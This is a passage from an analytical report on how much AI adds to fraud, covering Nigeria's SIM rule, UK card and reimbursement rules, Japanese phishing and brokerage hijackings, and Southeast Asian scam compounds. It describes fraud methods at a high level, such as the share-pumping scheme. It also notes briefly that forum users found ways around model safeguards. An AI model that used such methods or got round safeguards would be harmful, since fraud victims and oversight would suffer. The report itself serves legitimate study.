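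Enforcement was gradual. Techeconomy reports that phone companies barred over 40 million lines in March 2024 alone, that the authorities suspended the policy after unrest, and that the final deadline came in mid-September. Active lines fell from 224.7 million to 164.9 million over the year, but part of the drop was a correction to one operator's subscriber count, according to Tech Digest. Globacom alone accounted for about 41 million of the 44 million lines lost in the year to April 2025, according to figures from Tribune Online. The fall in lines may therefore greatly overstate how many working SIM cards fraudsters lost.

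INTERPOL cites a newspaper article about deleted phone lines for the reduction in fraud. For the shift, it cites a report by Sumsub, which sells identity checks and has data only on its own clients' checks. According to IT Edge News, Sumsub's fraud rate for Nigeria fell by 54 per cent in 2025, to 2.7 per cent. Mali's rose by 131 per cent and Cameroon's by 18 per cent, both to 4.9 per cent. *African economies face uneven fortunes in combating fraud* (Sibanda, 2025) lists Tanzania among the countries with rapid growth in deepfakes, but reports that deepfakes made up only 0.71 per cent of its fraud attempts.

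The timing of the fall in fraud fits Nigeria's SIM rule better than INTERPOL's account suggests. INTERPOL places the reduction in 2024, but OCCRP's *Identity Fraud in Africa Rises Sharply, Deepfakes Lead* (2024) reports that Sumsub named Nigeria Africa's leading hotspot that year. Nigeria's fraud rate fell in 2025, after the rule's final deadline. However, rates also fell by 60 per cent in Algeria, 42 per cent in Kenya and 31 per cent in South Africa, where the rule did not apply. Sumsub credits both the SIM rule and a police crackdown in Nigeria, while a central bank official quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria* credits the link between bank identity numbers and national ones.

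Nigerian payment data show no comparable improvement. Eseaga (2026), in *NIBSS*, reports figures from the country's interbank settlement company. Fraud losses halved from ₦52.26 billion in 2024 to ₦25.85 billion in 2025, but one incident accounted for ₦31.1 billion of the 2024 total. Excluding that incident, losses rose by 22 per cent. The number of cases fell by only 4 per cent, and even that may be due to reporting, which fell by 34 per cent in the last quarter. Fewer people may have tried to open accounts with false identities while fraud through existing accounts continued.

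The new hotspots also differ between reports. IT-Online lists Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A report on cryptocurrency firms, covered by BusinessGhana, puts Senegal first, with Mali, Tanzania, Chad, Uganda and Cameroon also above 5 per cent. Cameroon's place looks fairly secure because it appears on both lists, but its rate was already about 4 per cent before the supposed shift.

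To prove displacement, researchers would need to show that fraud in Nigeria fell by more than in similar countries without the rule, and that the fall began when enforcement did. They would also need to find a later rise in the same kinds of fraud in Cameroon, Mali or Tanzania, beyond the rise in countries that Nigerian offenders could not easily use. The most direct evidence would be the same offenders, devices or bank accounts appearing in both Nigeria and one of those countries. Daily Nation reported evidence closer to this kind in Kenya, where it followed a known SIM-swap network from the trading centres of Mulot as it changed base during a police crackdown.

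Identity-check companies could do the same with faces. TechCabal's *69% of Africa’s biometric fintech fraud is now AI-generated, says report* describes one syndicate that used 100 stolen faces in over 160,000 attempts in a single month of 2025. If such faces disappeared from Nigerian checks in September 2024 and appeared in Malian ones soon after, that would be strong evidence of displacement. Because one syndicate can make so many attempts, a count of attempts is a poor guide to the number of offenders.

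Sumsub's finding that deepfakes make up nearly 10 per cent of fraud attempts in Kenya also needs careful interpretation, because overall fraud there fell by 42 per cent. If the number of deepfake attempts had stayed the same, that fall alone would have raised their share by 72 per cent.

### What happened when payment cards got chips

Card fraud is an older example with a clearer mechanism. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a blank card, whereas a chip is much harder to counterfeit. Countries adopted chips at different times, so criminals could still use a copied British card in countries where machines read the stripe. UK Finance says that criminals typically used counterfeits in those countries, and that this fraud has fallen since 2008 as chips spread through Britain and then the rest of the world.

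Losses from counterfeit British cards fell 87 per cent, from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. A thief with the same copying device could steal less because fewer places accepted the copy. This is good evidence that differences between countries' payment systems can determine where a criminal tool works.

The chip does not protect purchases made by phone or internet, because the shop never reads it. The number of cards that criminals used for this kind of fraud grew from 1.44 million in 2016 to 3.20 million in 2025. The chip may have displaced some fraud to these purchases, but online shopping also expanded. Total losses barely changed, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million, so the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Banks added one-time passcodes to online purchases, and criminals responded by talking customers into revealing them.

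### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gives receiving banks a reason to act against the mule accounts used to cash out, as well as giving sending banks a reason to stop the payment. A Reuters report by Seers describes Britain as the only country with such a requirement.

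Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams over Britain's main instant payment system was about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. That equals £73 million a year. Monthly scam payments fell from around 40,000 to 35,000. UK Finance, however, recorded a rise over the same period:

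| Authorised fraud losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| Investment scams | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Purchase scams | £85.9m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Total without investment scams | £351.9m | £325.9m | £354.9m |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources date scams. Frontier Economics counted each scam in the month it happened, while UK Finance counted it on the date the bank closed the claim. People can take years to realise that an investment is fake, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rule. But the last row of the table excludes investment scams and still shows no fall between 2023 and 2025. Purchase scams rose too, and their victims usually find out fairly soon, when the goods fail to arrive.

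The remaining gap may come from payments that the rule does not cover. UK Finance includes international transfers and larger businesses, which the evaluation leaves out. The consumer group Which? sees sharp increases in international transfers and transfers within the same bank, both outside the rule, as a sign of more sophisticated AI-driven scams. But the same increases would appear if offenders switched to these transfers to avoid the rule, even if their tools had not changed. Frontier Economics also considers it possible that some fraud has shifted in this way.

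The estimate of a 21 per cent fall has weaknesses. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, before victims had reported all the scams from the rule's first year, whereas they had had much longer to report scams from 2023. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group in Britain for comparison. The largest reductions came at firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand. We would expect this if the rule worked, but firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

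Losses had also begun to fall before the rule took effect. Plenitude Consulting, summarising the regulator's data, reports that they were 18 per cent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Banks may have prepared early, since the regulator had settled the rules in December 2023, or the decline may have had other causes. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* gave UK Finance's original finding that cases fell by 20 per cent in 2024, but the current figures show a fall of less than 1 per cent.

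Ireland, which is close to Britain and has no such rule, offers a rough comparison. Payment fraud there rose by 27 per cent in 2025, to €179 million, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). Britain's total for all payment fraud rose by only 4 per cent. The contrast is consistent with some benefit from Britain's defences, but one year of data from two countries with different reporting systems cannot establish it.

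In the 18 months to March 2026, firms returned £316 million to victims, or 88 per cent of the losses within the rule's scope, according to the PSR (2026). Reimbursement moves the loss from victims to firms, but offenders still keep whatever the firms fail to recover.

Frontier Economics expects that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, but could not say by how much. The rule's estimated effect depends heavily on what losses would have been without it. If losses would have stayed at their 2023 level, the rule cut them by 21 per cent. If AI and other changes would have raised them by 10 per cent, it cut them by 28 per cent. If they would have stayed 18 per cent below their 2023 level for reasons unrelated to the rule, it cut them by only about 4 per cent.

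## Did language models expose Japan to foreign fraud?

Language can also protect potential victims, because people are quicker to distrust a bank notice full of mistakes. Many security specialists believe that Japanese protected its speakers this way until generative AI removed the protection. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember of the email-security company Proofpoint says that phishing, which tricks people into entering passwords or card details on a fake website, was rare in Japanese for years. Hackers could not write the language or match its cultural expectations, he says, but ChatGPT now does both for them, and "that barrier that Japan used to have is no longer." *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*, by an IT journalist writing for Nippon.com, likewise says that the difficulty of natural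 Japanese used to be the country's greatest defence against hackers abroad.

Phishing in Japanese did surge in 2025, and offenders hijacked thousands of brokerage accounts. Whether AI caused either is much less clear.

### What Proofpoint counted

The most widely quoted figure comes from May 2025. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May*, Proofpoint recorded 770 million scam emails that month, a record. Of the 240 million with usable sender data, 81.4 per cent targeted Japanese speakers.

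That makes about 195 million emails, or 25 per cent of the 770 million. The 530 million emails without sender data could have been aimed at anyone, so the true share is between 25 and 94 per cent. The headline figure is right only if emails with and without sender data had similar targets. Proofpoint also sees only about a quarter of the world's email, and its customers may not be typical.

The figure is good evidence that somebody was sending Japanese speakers an enormous amount of phishing. We can infer little from it about how many offenders there were or how many people they fooled, because a single campaign can contain tens of millions of messages. Some of the messages also reach people who cannot read Japanese. *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails* (Duncan, 2026) describes them arriving for at least a year at the addresses of an English-language security blog, where ordinary spam filters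 catch them all.

Proofpoint's figures also did not measure whether people or AI wrote the emails. Its Japanese spokesperson, Yukimi Sota, credits generative AI with making their wording natural, but the figures count emails by the audience they targeted, and that count would be the same if people had written every one.

### A phishing kit, weak logins and a new way to profit

Sota also said that most of the emails aimed at Japan used one Chinese-language criminal program. This is presumably CoGUI, a phishing kit, or package of ready-made fake websites. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* attributes the campaigns to several groups, probably Chinese-speaking, which sent 172 million messages in January 2025 alone, most of them posing as Amazon. In *Beyond CoGUI*, Liu, Song and colleagues date the kit's launch to September 2024. Within a few months its seller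 was advertising fake sites for more than 40 Japanese services, partly as revenge for Japan's wartime conduct in China.

A kit makes language less of an obstacle even without AI, because one good translation can serve every buyer. Suppose a seller pays a translator $200 for an email that buyers send to 10 million people. The translation costs 0.002 cents per message, so a free AI translation would save very little.

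Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing, which collects reports from the public, warns that criminals often copy real company emails, as FORSMILE's *【証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら】リンクは開かず、ブックマークか公式アプリで確認する* (2026) explains. Copying requires no translation, so the notice is in perfect Japanese even if the criminal cannot read it.

Kalember's own example was a different kind of fraud, in which someone poses as a supplier and asks a school district to change its billing details. AI could help a foreign offender a great deal with this, because each message has to be newly written in the right tone for one reader. But the mass emails behind the 81.4 per cent mostly imitated account notices from famous brands.

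The brokerage thefts also required a way to make money from the accounts. According to the Nippon.com article, these accounts used to seem safe because a thief who sold the shares would still need a bank account in the victim's name to withdraw the proceeds. In 2025, offenders avoided the need to withdraw money by selling the victim's holdings and using the proceeds to buy thinly traded shares, which they had apparently bought for themselves beforehand. When the price rose, they profited on their own shares. Trading in one such stock rose from tens of thousands of shares a day to 4.46 million on 26 March.

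This removed the cash-out problem that usually limits fraud from abroad. It also gave criminals a use for brokerage passwords they had already stolen, so account hijackings could rise without any improvement in phishing emails.

Brokers were an easy target for other reasons too. They had weaker login security than banks or card companies, partly because customers wanted to trade quickly. Japan had also expanded its tax-free investment accounts in 2024. The Financial Services Agency (2025), the country's financial regulator, counted about 27 million of them in June 2025, though many of their owners will have been investing for years. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, suspects that Japanese email providers were slow to adopt better filters, which would fit Duncan's experience of easily stopping the same kind of email.

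### Hijacked accounts month by month

We can compare these explanations with the regulator's monthly counts of unauthorised access and trading. The table combines those counts, from the Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026), with later figures from 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件 前月の3件から急増、売却額は約48億円* (2026).

| Month | Accounts hijacked | Of these, with unauthorised trades | Changes in defences or in the kit |
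|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 144 | 69 | |
| Feb 2025 | 97 | 34 | |
| Mar 2025 | 2,321 | 935 | |
| Apr 2025 | 5,490 | 3,033 | |
| May 2025 | 3,404 | 2,440 | Brokers move towards extra login checks; first CoGUI service closes |
| Jun 2025 | 1,864 | 920 | 76 brokers have promised to make extra checks compulsory |
| Jul 2025 | 1,098 | 929 | |
| Aug 2025 | 1,448 | 654 | |
| Sep 2025 | 325 | 195 | |
| Oct 2025 | 776 | 375 | New guidelines require phishing-resistant logins |
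| Nov 2025 | 363 | 157 | CoGUI's successor drops its fake brokerage sites |
| Dec 2025 | 382 | 116 | |
| Jan 2026 | 329 | 146 | |
| Feb 2026 | 216 | 171 | |
| Mar 2026 | 158 | 121 | |
| Apr 2026 | 340 | 101 | |
| May 2026 | 222 | 106 | |
| Jun 2026 | 171 | 104 | Deadline for phishing-resistant logins |
| Jul 2026 | 18 | 5 | |
| Aug 2026 | 42 | 25 | |
| Sep 2026 | 43 | 3 | |
| Oct 2026 | 168 | 139 | Microsoft seizes CoGUI's web domains |

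In April 2025 alone, offenders sold about ¥162.5 billion of shares from hijacked accounts. This is not what victims lost, because the shares the offenders bought stayed in the accounts, and the total includes every repeated trade in the same account.

Other official counts are much lower. MLex's *Japan reports 34% jump in data breaches in 2025* (2026) gives 7,190 recorded cases of unauthorised access to computers of every kind that year, while the regulator counted about 17,700 at brokers alone. A researcher who used the smaller series would miss most of the surge.

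The first defences were voluntary. In the spring of 2025, brokers began to require multi-factor authentication, which adds another check, such as a one-time code, to the password. By June, 76 brokers had promised to make it compulsory, but *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May* (Kirui, 2025) reports that it was still optional for many customers. Hijackings fell by 94 per cent between April and September.

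A fake website can also collect a one-time code, which the offender can use immediately. The regulator therefore amended its guidelines on 15 October 2025 to require logins that resist phishing, in principle by the end of June 2026. The usual choice is a passkey, a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine website, so the customer has no code to give away.

Hijackings fell from 171 in June 2026 to 18 in July, the month after the deadline. Late reports are unlikely to close much of that gap. The regulator's October 2025 table listed 262 hijackings for September 2025, and that figure later rose by 24 per cent to 325. Even if July's count doubled, it would be far below June's.

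Better logins are probably the main reason for the decline, but other things changed too. Brokers warned their customers, and the stock exchange watched more closely for suspicious trades, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATO Katsunobu, Minister of Finance* (2025). The first CoGUI service closed in late May, after security companies published reports on it.

The fraud's spread between firms is better evidence for the role of logins. The number of brokers with unauthorised trades rose from 10 in April 2025 to 16 in May, while hijackings fell. Kirui reports that offenders were moving from large brokers to smaller ones whose security may have been weaker. Stronger checks at the largest firms would cause that shift, but a general loss of interest in Japanese brokerage accounts would not.

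The rebound in October 2026 is harder to explain. Hijackings quadrupled to 168, and offenders traded in 83 per cent of the accounts they entered, up from 7 per cent in September. The regulator gave no reason. Some brokers had not finished introducing the new logins, and offenders may have exploited those gaps. Phishing may not account for every case. *岩井コスモ証券、サイバー攻撃で7口座に不正売買注文・5口座で約定* (三村, 2026) reports that intruders breached a supplier of the broker Iwai Cosmo and placed orders in seven customers' accounts. By 17 November the anti-phishing council was warning of more phishing in brokers' names, including fake notices about compulsory passkeys.

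Even so, October's total was 97 per cent below the peak of April 2025, although language models had improved greatly in between. The number of hijacked accounts must therefore depend on more than how fluently the models write. The decline does not rule out that AI contributed to the peak, because passkeys protect accounts from phishing emails however well they are written.

### Did the fraud move to banks or cards?

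Offenders who could no longer enter brokerage accounts might have turned to banks. Online banking fraud losses did reach a record ¥10.4 billion in 2025, up about ¥1.7 billion, according to China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026). Companies lost about ¥4.7 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. These figures imply that individuals' losses fell by roughly a quarter, from at least ¥7.5 billion to about ¥5.7 billion.

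We would not expect that if offenders had simply moved from people's shares to their savings. Police attribute the surge in company losses to callers who pose as bank staff and direct employees to fake websites, according to 日本時事新聞's *日本狙うフィッシングの基盤、米裁判所の命令で停止 警察庁がマイクロソフト・JC3と連携* (2026). The annual totals could still hide a shift late in the year.

The evidence on cards is thinner. emailexpert's *Japan’s anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* lists Amazon, Visa, Apple, Sumitomo Mitsui Card and Docomo as the names that phishing emails used most in June 2026, with no broker among them. CoGUI's successor had removed its fake brokerage sites the previous November, so some of its users probably turned to other targets. But most CoGUI campaigns had posed as Amazon even before the brokerage thefts took off. Eight card companies also began working together to close phishing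 sites in April 2025, and five more joined a year later, according to their joint announcement (2026). Card losses may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to brokers.

Phishing in general appears to have declined. The council received 2.45 million reports in 2025 and about 730,000 in the first half of 2026, which is about 40 per cent below the half-yearly average for 2025. But police say AI has made phishing harder to recognise, so part of the fall could come from people failing to notice it.

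Other online fraud grew. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) gives losses of ¥176 billion in the first half of 2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. According to its September reports, the council received no phishing emails in brokers' names that month but many emails that used those names to invite people to investment seminars or chat groups. This hints that some offenders may have switched to such schemes. They depend on persuasion rather than stolen passwords, so stronger logins would not stop them and fluent Japanese would matter more.

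### Does the language explanation fit the dates?

If language was the barrier, fraud against Japanese speakers should have risen once chatbots could write fluent Japanese, which they could by 2023 at the latest. Proofpoint's worldwide count of malicious emails began to climb around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's public launch. The monthly count stayed between 100 and 200 million until the end of 2024, then passed 500 million in 2025. This largest increase came within months of CoGUI's launch and too late to be an immediate effect of fluent chatbots.

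Japan had phishing before then. In 2020, Proofpoint published a report on mass campaigns in Japanese that used similar techniques. Kalember may be right that the language barrier made fraud in Japanese rarer, but it did not stop mass phishing.

The brokerage thefts fit the language explanation even less well. CoGUI traffic peaked in January 2025, when offenders hijacked only 144 brokerage accounts. Between February and April, the monthly number rose from 97 to 5,490, a 57-fold increase. Language models' Japanese did not improve enough in two months to explain that increase. A newly discovered way to profit from poorly protected accounts could, especially if criminals already held some of the passwords.

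The language explanation could still be right if criminals took time to adopt the new tools. A delay of two years is possible in an underground trade that depends on a few suppliers. CoGUI's makers may also have used AI to write their messages. In that case AI helped to produce the kit, and its effect would depend on how much slower or worse the kit would have been with copied emails and a human translator.

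Sota noted that emails aimed at Japan fell sharply around the Lunar New Year, from late January to early February 2025. This is a small clue to what limited their volume. Fluent text was still available over the holiday, so the offenders' working hours were probably the tighter limit.

### Does it fit other countries?

If language models exposed Japan to foreign fraud, they should also have exposed other countries whose languages few foreign fraudsters write well, such as South Korea and Finland. Taiwan is a weaker test, since the Chinese-speaking groups that use CoGUI could already write to people there. Trend Micro's *多要素認証の必須化後も減っていない「証券口座乗っ取り」の現状* reports that in recent years attacks similar to the Japanese brokerage thefts had appeared in Europe, America, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Vietnam. The method evidently worked in places with very different languages. But Trend Micro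 gives no monthly figures for those places, so we can't tell from its report whether fraud in South Korea or Taiwan rose when models became fluent.

The companies that CoGUI's sellers chose to imitate are more informative. Liu and colleagues list more than 70 Japanese brands, two South Korean phone companies and none from Taiwan or Finland. If AI had made every language equally easy to write in, the sellers could have added Korean banks with little effort. Their focus on Japan suggests they had another reason, such as its brokers' weak logins, demand from existing customers or the hostility in the kit's advertising. The list includes Bulgaria's postal service and a Turkish road-toll service, so the sellers were willing to work in smaller languages. CoGUI may also have few Korean brands because other kits specialised in Korea.

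South Korea's language may partly explain its low rate of scam victims in the twelve-country survey, but a single survey cannot show whether that protection later weakened. A better test would track monthly losses from the same kinds of phishing in South Korea and Finland, starting before 2023. If losses rose in both countries soon after chatbots became fluent in Korean and Finnish, that would support Kalember's claim. If they stayed flat while Japan's rose in 2025, the kit and the brokerage method would be more convincing explanations.

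### How much of the surge can be assigned to AI?

AI may have provided uplift even though it doesn't explain the timing, because the causes of a successful fraud multiply each other's effects. Suppose that fluent AI-written emails doubled the number of people who gave up their passwords throughout early 2025. Without AI, offenders would have hijacked about 49 accounts in February instead of 97, and 2,745 in April instead of 5,490. Hijackings would have risen 57-fold either way, so AI would explain none of the increase. But half of April's hijackings would still count as uplift, and the same improvement in the emails would have added 57 times as many hijackings in April as in February.

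The doubling is hypothetical and probably too large for this kind of fraud. AI could hardly have improved the Japanese in messages copied from real notices, and a single translator could have done the same work for all the offenders who bought a template. AI may still have saved offenders time or let them change their messages more often, as with the emails about American tariffs that Proofpoint saw in April 2025.

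This evidence suggests that AI contributed little to the surge in mass phishing or to the brokerage thefts, though the available figures are not enough to estimate its share. AI may have contributed far more to fraud that requires new messages in Japanese for each victim, such as false supplier requests and long investment scams. Neither Proofpoint's 81.4 per cent nor the regulator's count of hijacked accounts measures that kind of fraud.

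## How does the offenders' location affect where harm appears?

Offenders often use AI in one country to take money from people in another. This probably happened with the phishing aimed at Japan, and it is common in investment and romance fraud from Southeast Asia. Gil's *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* describes an Australian couple who clicked on an online advert for a low-risk pension investment and lost over $2.5 million. If they reported it, the loss appears in Australian statistics, wherever the offenders were. The husband, Kim Sawyer, remembers a believable man with a British accent. Sawyer could have been talking to a British accomplice or hearing a voice that AI had altered.

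A country's own use of AI, or its rules on AI, may therefore be a poor guide to the attacks its people receive. Suppose fraud costs a country $100 million a year, with $80 million going to groups abroad and $20 million to local groups. AI has doubled what each group takes, so uplift is $50 million. The country then bans AI, and every local offender obeys. Local takings fall to $10 million and total losses to $90 million. A researcher who treated the ban as a test of AI's effect would find uplift of only $10 million, a fifth of the true amount.

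Rules in the AI developer's country could do more, because they can apply to a model wherever its users are. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports on an investigation that found that technology from American companies was behind much of the scam industry's growth, including in Southeast Asia.

It can also be unclear whether a published total covers offenders or victims in a region. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams caused losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. Fortune (2026) attributes these losses to criminal groups based in Southeast Asia. Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, describes them as losses from scams across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. If those are the victims' countries, the total would include money that Australians lost to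 other Australians, but leave out the estimated $10 billion a year that Americans lose to Southeast Asian fraud centres, a figure reported in Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026).

### Scam compounds as workplaces

Scam compounds are guarded sites where managers house workers who defraud people online. Some workers come voluntarily, but many are victims of trafficking. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) puts the number of workers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at up to 300,000. Recruiters have lured people from more than 80 countries, often with fake adverts for well-paid jobs (Farge, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging*, 2026). Workers who miss their quotas risk beatings or torture. Gil reports that a former centre in Manila had a torture chamber for punishing workers.

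C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes the software in these workplaces in detail. C4ADS, an American non-profit that researches conflict and security, worked with the Associated Press to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then examined two sets of tools the scammers had used. One was a messaging program that translates between more than 100 languages, so a worker can chat with several targets in different languages and Chinese-speaking managers can read the conversations. A built-in chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, helps the worker pose as an expert.

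The other set came from 007TG, a company that has since closed. One of its programs put a worker's conversations from 15 platforms on a single screen, suggested replies and kept notes on each target, much as sales software does for customers. Another took random screenshots of employees' computers and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. Compound managers could use these reports to find workers who were falling behind.

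C4ADS documented what the software offered but did not estimate how much more money scam workers brought in by using it. The monitoring program's code could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, but C4ADS could not determine which of them, if any, the monitoring itself used. Ordinary sales teams could use many of the same features, and Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both 007TG programs.

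OpenAI can see what ChatGPT users ask for, so its reports are better evidence of actual use. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that the company banned, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One Cambodian group invited Americans to an investment chat in which about half a dozen accounts posed as an expert and other investors. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate it in one block. A Nigerian group asked for advice on reaching wealthy people in Latin America. A centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

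OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages, write as invented people and make adverts for jobs in the city. They also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but OpenAI does not know how much they lost. OpenAI can see only activity on its own service and report only on the accounts it has identified.

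### What did AI add to the compounds?

Translation is probably AI's main contribution, because it lets workers defraud people whose language they cannot write. The uplift from language models depends on what a compound could have done without them, such as using older machine translation or recruiting more bilingual workers. The translation program that C4ADS examined offered ChatGPT alongside Google Translate and DeepL, which both existed years before ChatGPT. Language models may write more naturally and stay in character better, but neither C4ADS nor OpenAI measured how many more victims paid as a result.

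OpenAI found that most of the scammers it banned had fitted AI into methods they already used. Some of the office work, such as recording debts or assigning beds, needs only a spreadsheet. In the investment fraud most associated with the region, workers still spend weeks or months winning a target's trust before they mention money.

Compounds also need a place where the police leave them alone. New Lines Institute (2026) finds them clustered in special economic zones with little regulation, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Myanmar's civil war made it easy for scammers to set up fortified sites. The Manila centre's logbook listed politicians, municipal officials and police officers among its guests. These visits fit a wider pattern that Lusthaus describes, in which cybercriminals get protection from corrupt officials much more often than from organised crime groups.

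The money then has to reach the organisers, and this step does not depend on the quality of a chatbot. Koroleva reports that criminal groups in the region share financial infrastructure, so a fraud group can use laundering channels that also serve other kinds of crime. APG's *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking Report* (2026), from a regional anti-money-laundering body, identifies limited expertise in tracing cryptocurrency as a problem for investigators.

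A scam compound needs labour, protection and laundering as well as persuasive messages, so we cannot neatly divide its takings among them. Removing AI translation might halve what a group takes, and closing its only laundering channel might reduce it to almost nothing. C4ADS points out that reported fraud losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024, but those totals don't help with the division either, because they include fraud from everywhere.

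AI also helps the people scammers target. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This estimate only compares how often each use occurs, but one successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save.

### How do researchers find out where offenders are?

To compare AI's effect between offenders' countries, researchers first need to know where the offenders are. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, surveyed people who track them for a living. They contacted 245 specialists with at least five years' experience, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. For each of five types of crime, the specialists could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated each country's offenders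 from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. The index calculates a country's score for each type of crime as:

score = average rating × share of experts who named the country × 10

If half of the experts named a country and rated it 8 on average, it would score 40 out of 100. Russia scored highest overall, but countries specialise. Nigeria scored 52 for scams and 8 for attacks and extortion, while Russia scored 22 and 81. Lusthaus attributes the technical strength of Russia and its neighbours to good technical education, few legitimate jobs for programmers, an established hacking community and corruption. Online fraud in Nigeria seems to have grown out of older letter scams.

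The scores depend much more on how many experts name a country than on how highly they rate its offenders. Average ratings in the top 15 range only from 5.9 for South Africa to 8.8 for Russia, but overall scores range from 2.6 to 58.4. It therefore matters who the experts are, and only 8 came from Africa and 3 from South America, compared with 39 from Europe and 27 from North America. They could easily miss an African group that defrauds mainly other Africans. Bruce and colleagues also found that experts tended slightly to rate their own countries higher.

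No Southeast Asian country is in the index's top 15. The survey took place in 2021, so the index may be out of date. Compounds are also hard to assign to one country. The survey asked where offenders are based, but an expert thinking of a Cambodian compound with Chinese bosses might have named China.

Internet addresses cover more of the world but often give the wrong location for the offender. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2023) maps more than 600 million addresses from a public list of those linked to attacks, spam and other abuse. It excludes known anonymity services but acknowledges that the remaining addresses may belong to infected machines. Bruce and colleagues give the example of a Romanian offender who uses infected American computers to send people to fake websites in China. Attackers also prefer fast, well-connected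 machines, so a map of addresses tends to overstate how much crime comes from countries with good internet infrastructure.

Phone numbers have a similar weakness, because a country code identifies only where a number was issued, and offenders can rent or fake numbers. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) analyzes 175,430 scam exchanges that Reddit users posted between June 2020 and December 2025. The phone numbers came from 106 countries, but most were American or Canadian, perhaps because people trust local numbers more. The paper assigns 1,043 numbers to the Philippines, but some of these may be Australian because it lists +61, Australia's code, as a Philippine one.

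Court cases identify offenders more reliably, but a country with many prosecutions may simply have more active police. For the compounds, evidence from inside an operation is probably the most useful. The Poipet network's adverts for jobs in that city are better evidence of its location than an internet address.

### What do cybercrime forums show?

AI companies can report only on offenders they catch, whereas *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines what offenders tell each other. The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT" and "machine learning". This gave them 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed 3,203 by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further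 discussions. The conclusions therefore rest on a close reading of a small part of the archive.

They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners gained little, because they needed some programming knowledge to correct the models' mistakes and ready-made criminal scripts were already available. Skilled programmers saved time on ordinary code. The clearest benefits went to people running schemes that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, often for small profits. Safeguards also seem to have had some effect. From late 2024, users complained that ways around them usually stopped working within a week.

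An additional sample extends the study to 10 July 2026. By then, AI-assisted coding had become normal on many of the forums, but users often announced a finished project and then complained that they could not make money from it. The data end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

The study is much weaker evidence about compounds. It covers forums that anyone can join, and organised fraud groups tend to work in private. Hughes and colleagues say that their data offer little direct insight into AI in corporate or consumer fraud. Also, a language model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding, and coding is a small part of running a romance scam.

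Hughes and colleagues would expect a market for AI tools to have appeared on the forums if AI had brought large gains. C4ADS found such a market for organised fraud elsewhere, with 007TG alone running at least 13 channels on the messaging service Telegram. The lack of similar products on the forums therefore shows little about what compounds were buying.

Police describe a larger change. In the South China Morning Post, INTERPOL's head of cybercrime, Neal Jetton, says criminals in Asia and the South Pacific are using AI, ransomware services and sophisticated deception "on an industrial scale". Police and AI companies see organised cases that never reach a public forum, but the survey results reported with Jetton's statement count cybercrime and online scams, not AI use. OpenAI's reports are stronger evidence that organised groups use AI routinely. Like the forum study, they find that AI mostly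 speeds up existing methods.

### Does AI replace the workers, extend their reach or help operations move?

Cheap AI could change the compounds in several ways, with different effects on where harm appears.

| If AI mainly... | In the offenders' countries | In the victims' countries |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces workers | Fewer trafficked workers and smaller sites | Losses stay the same, or rise because fraud costs less to run |
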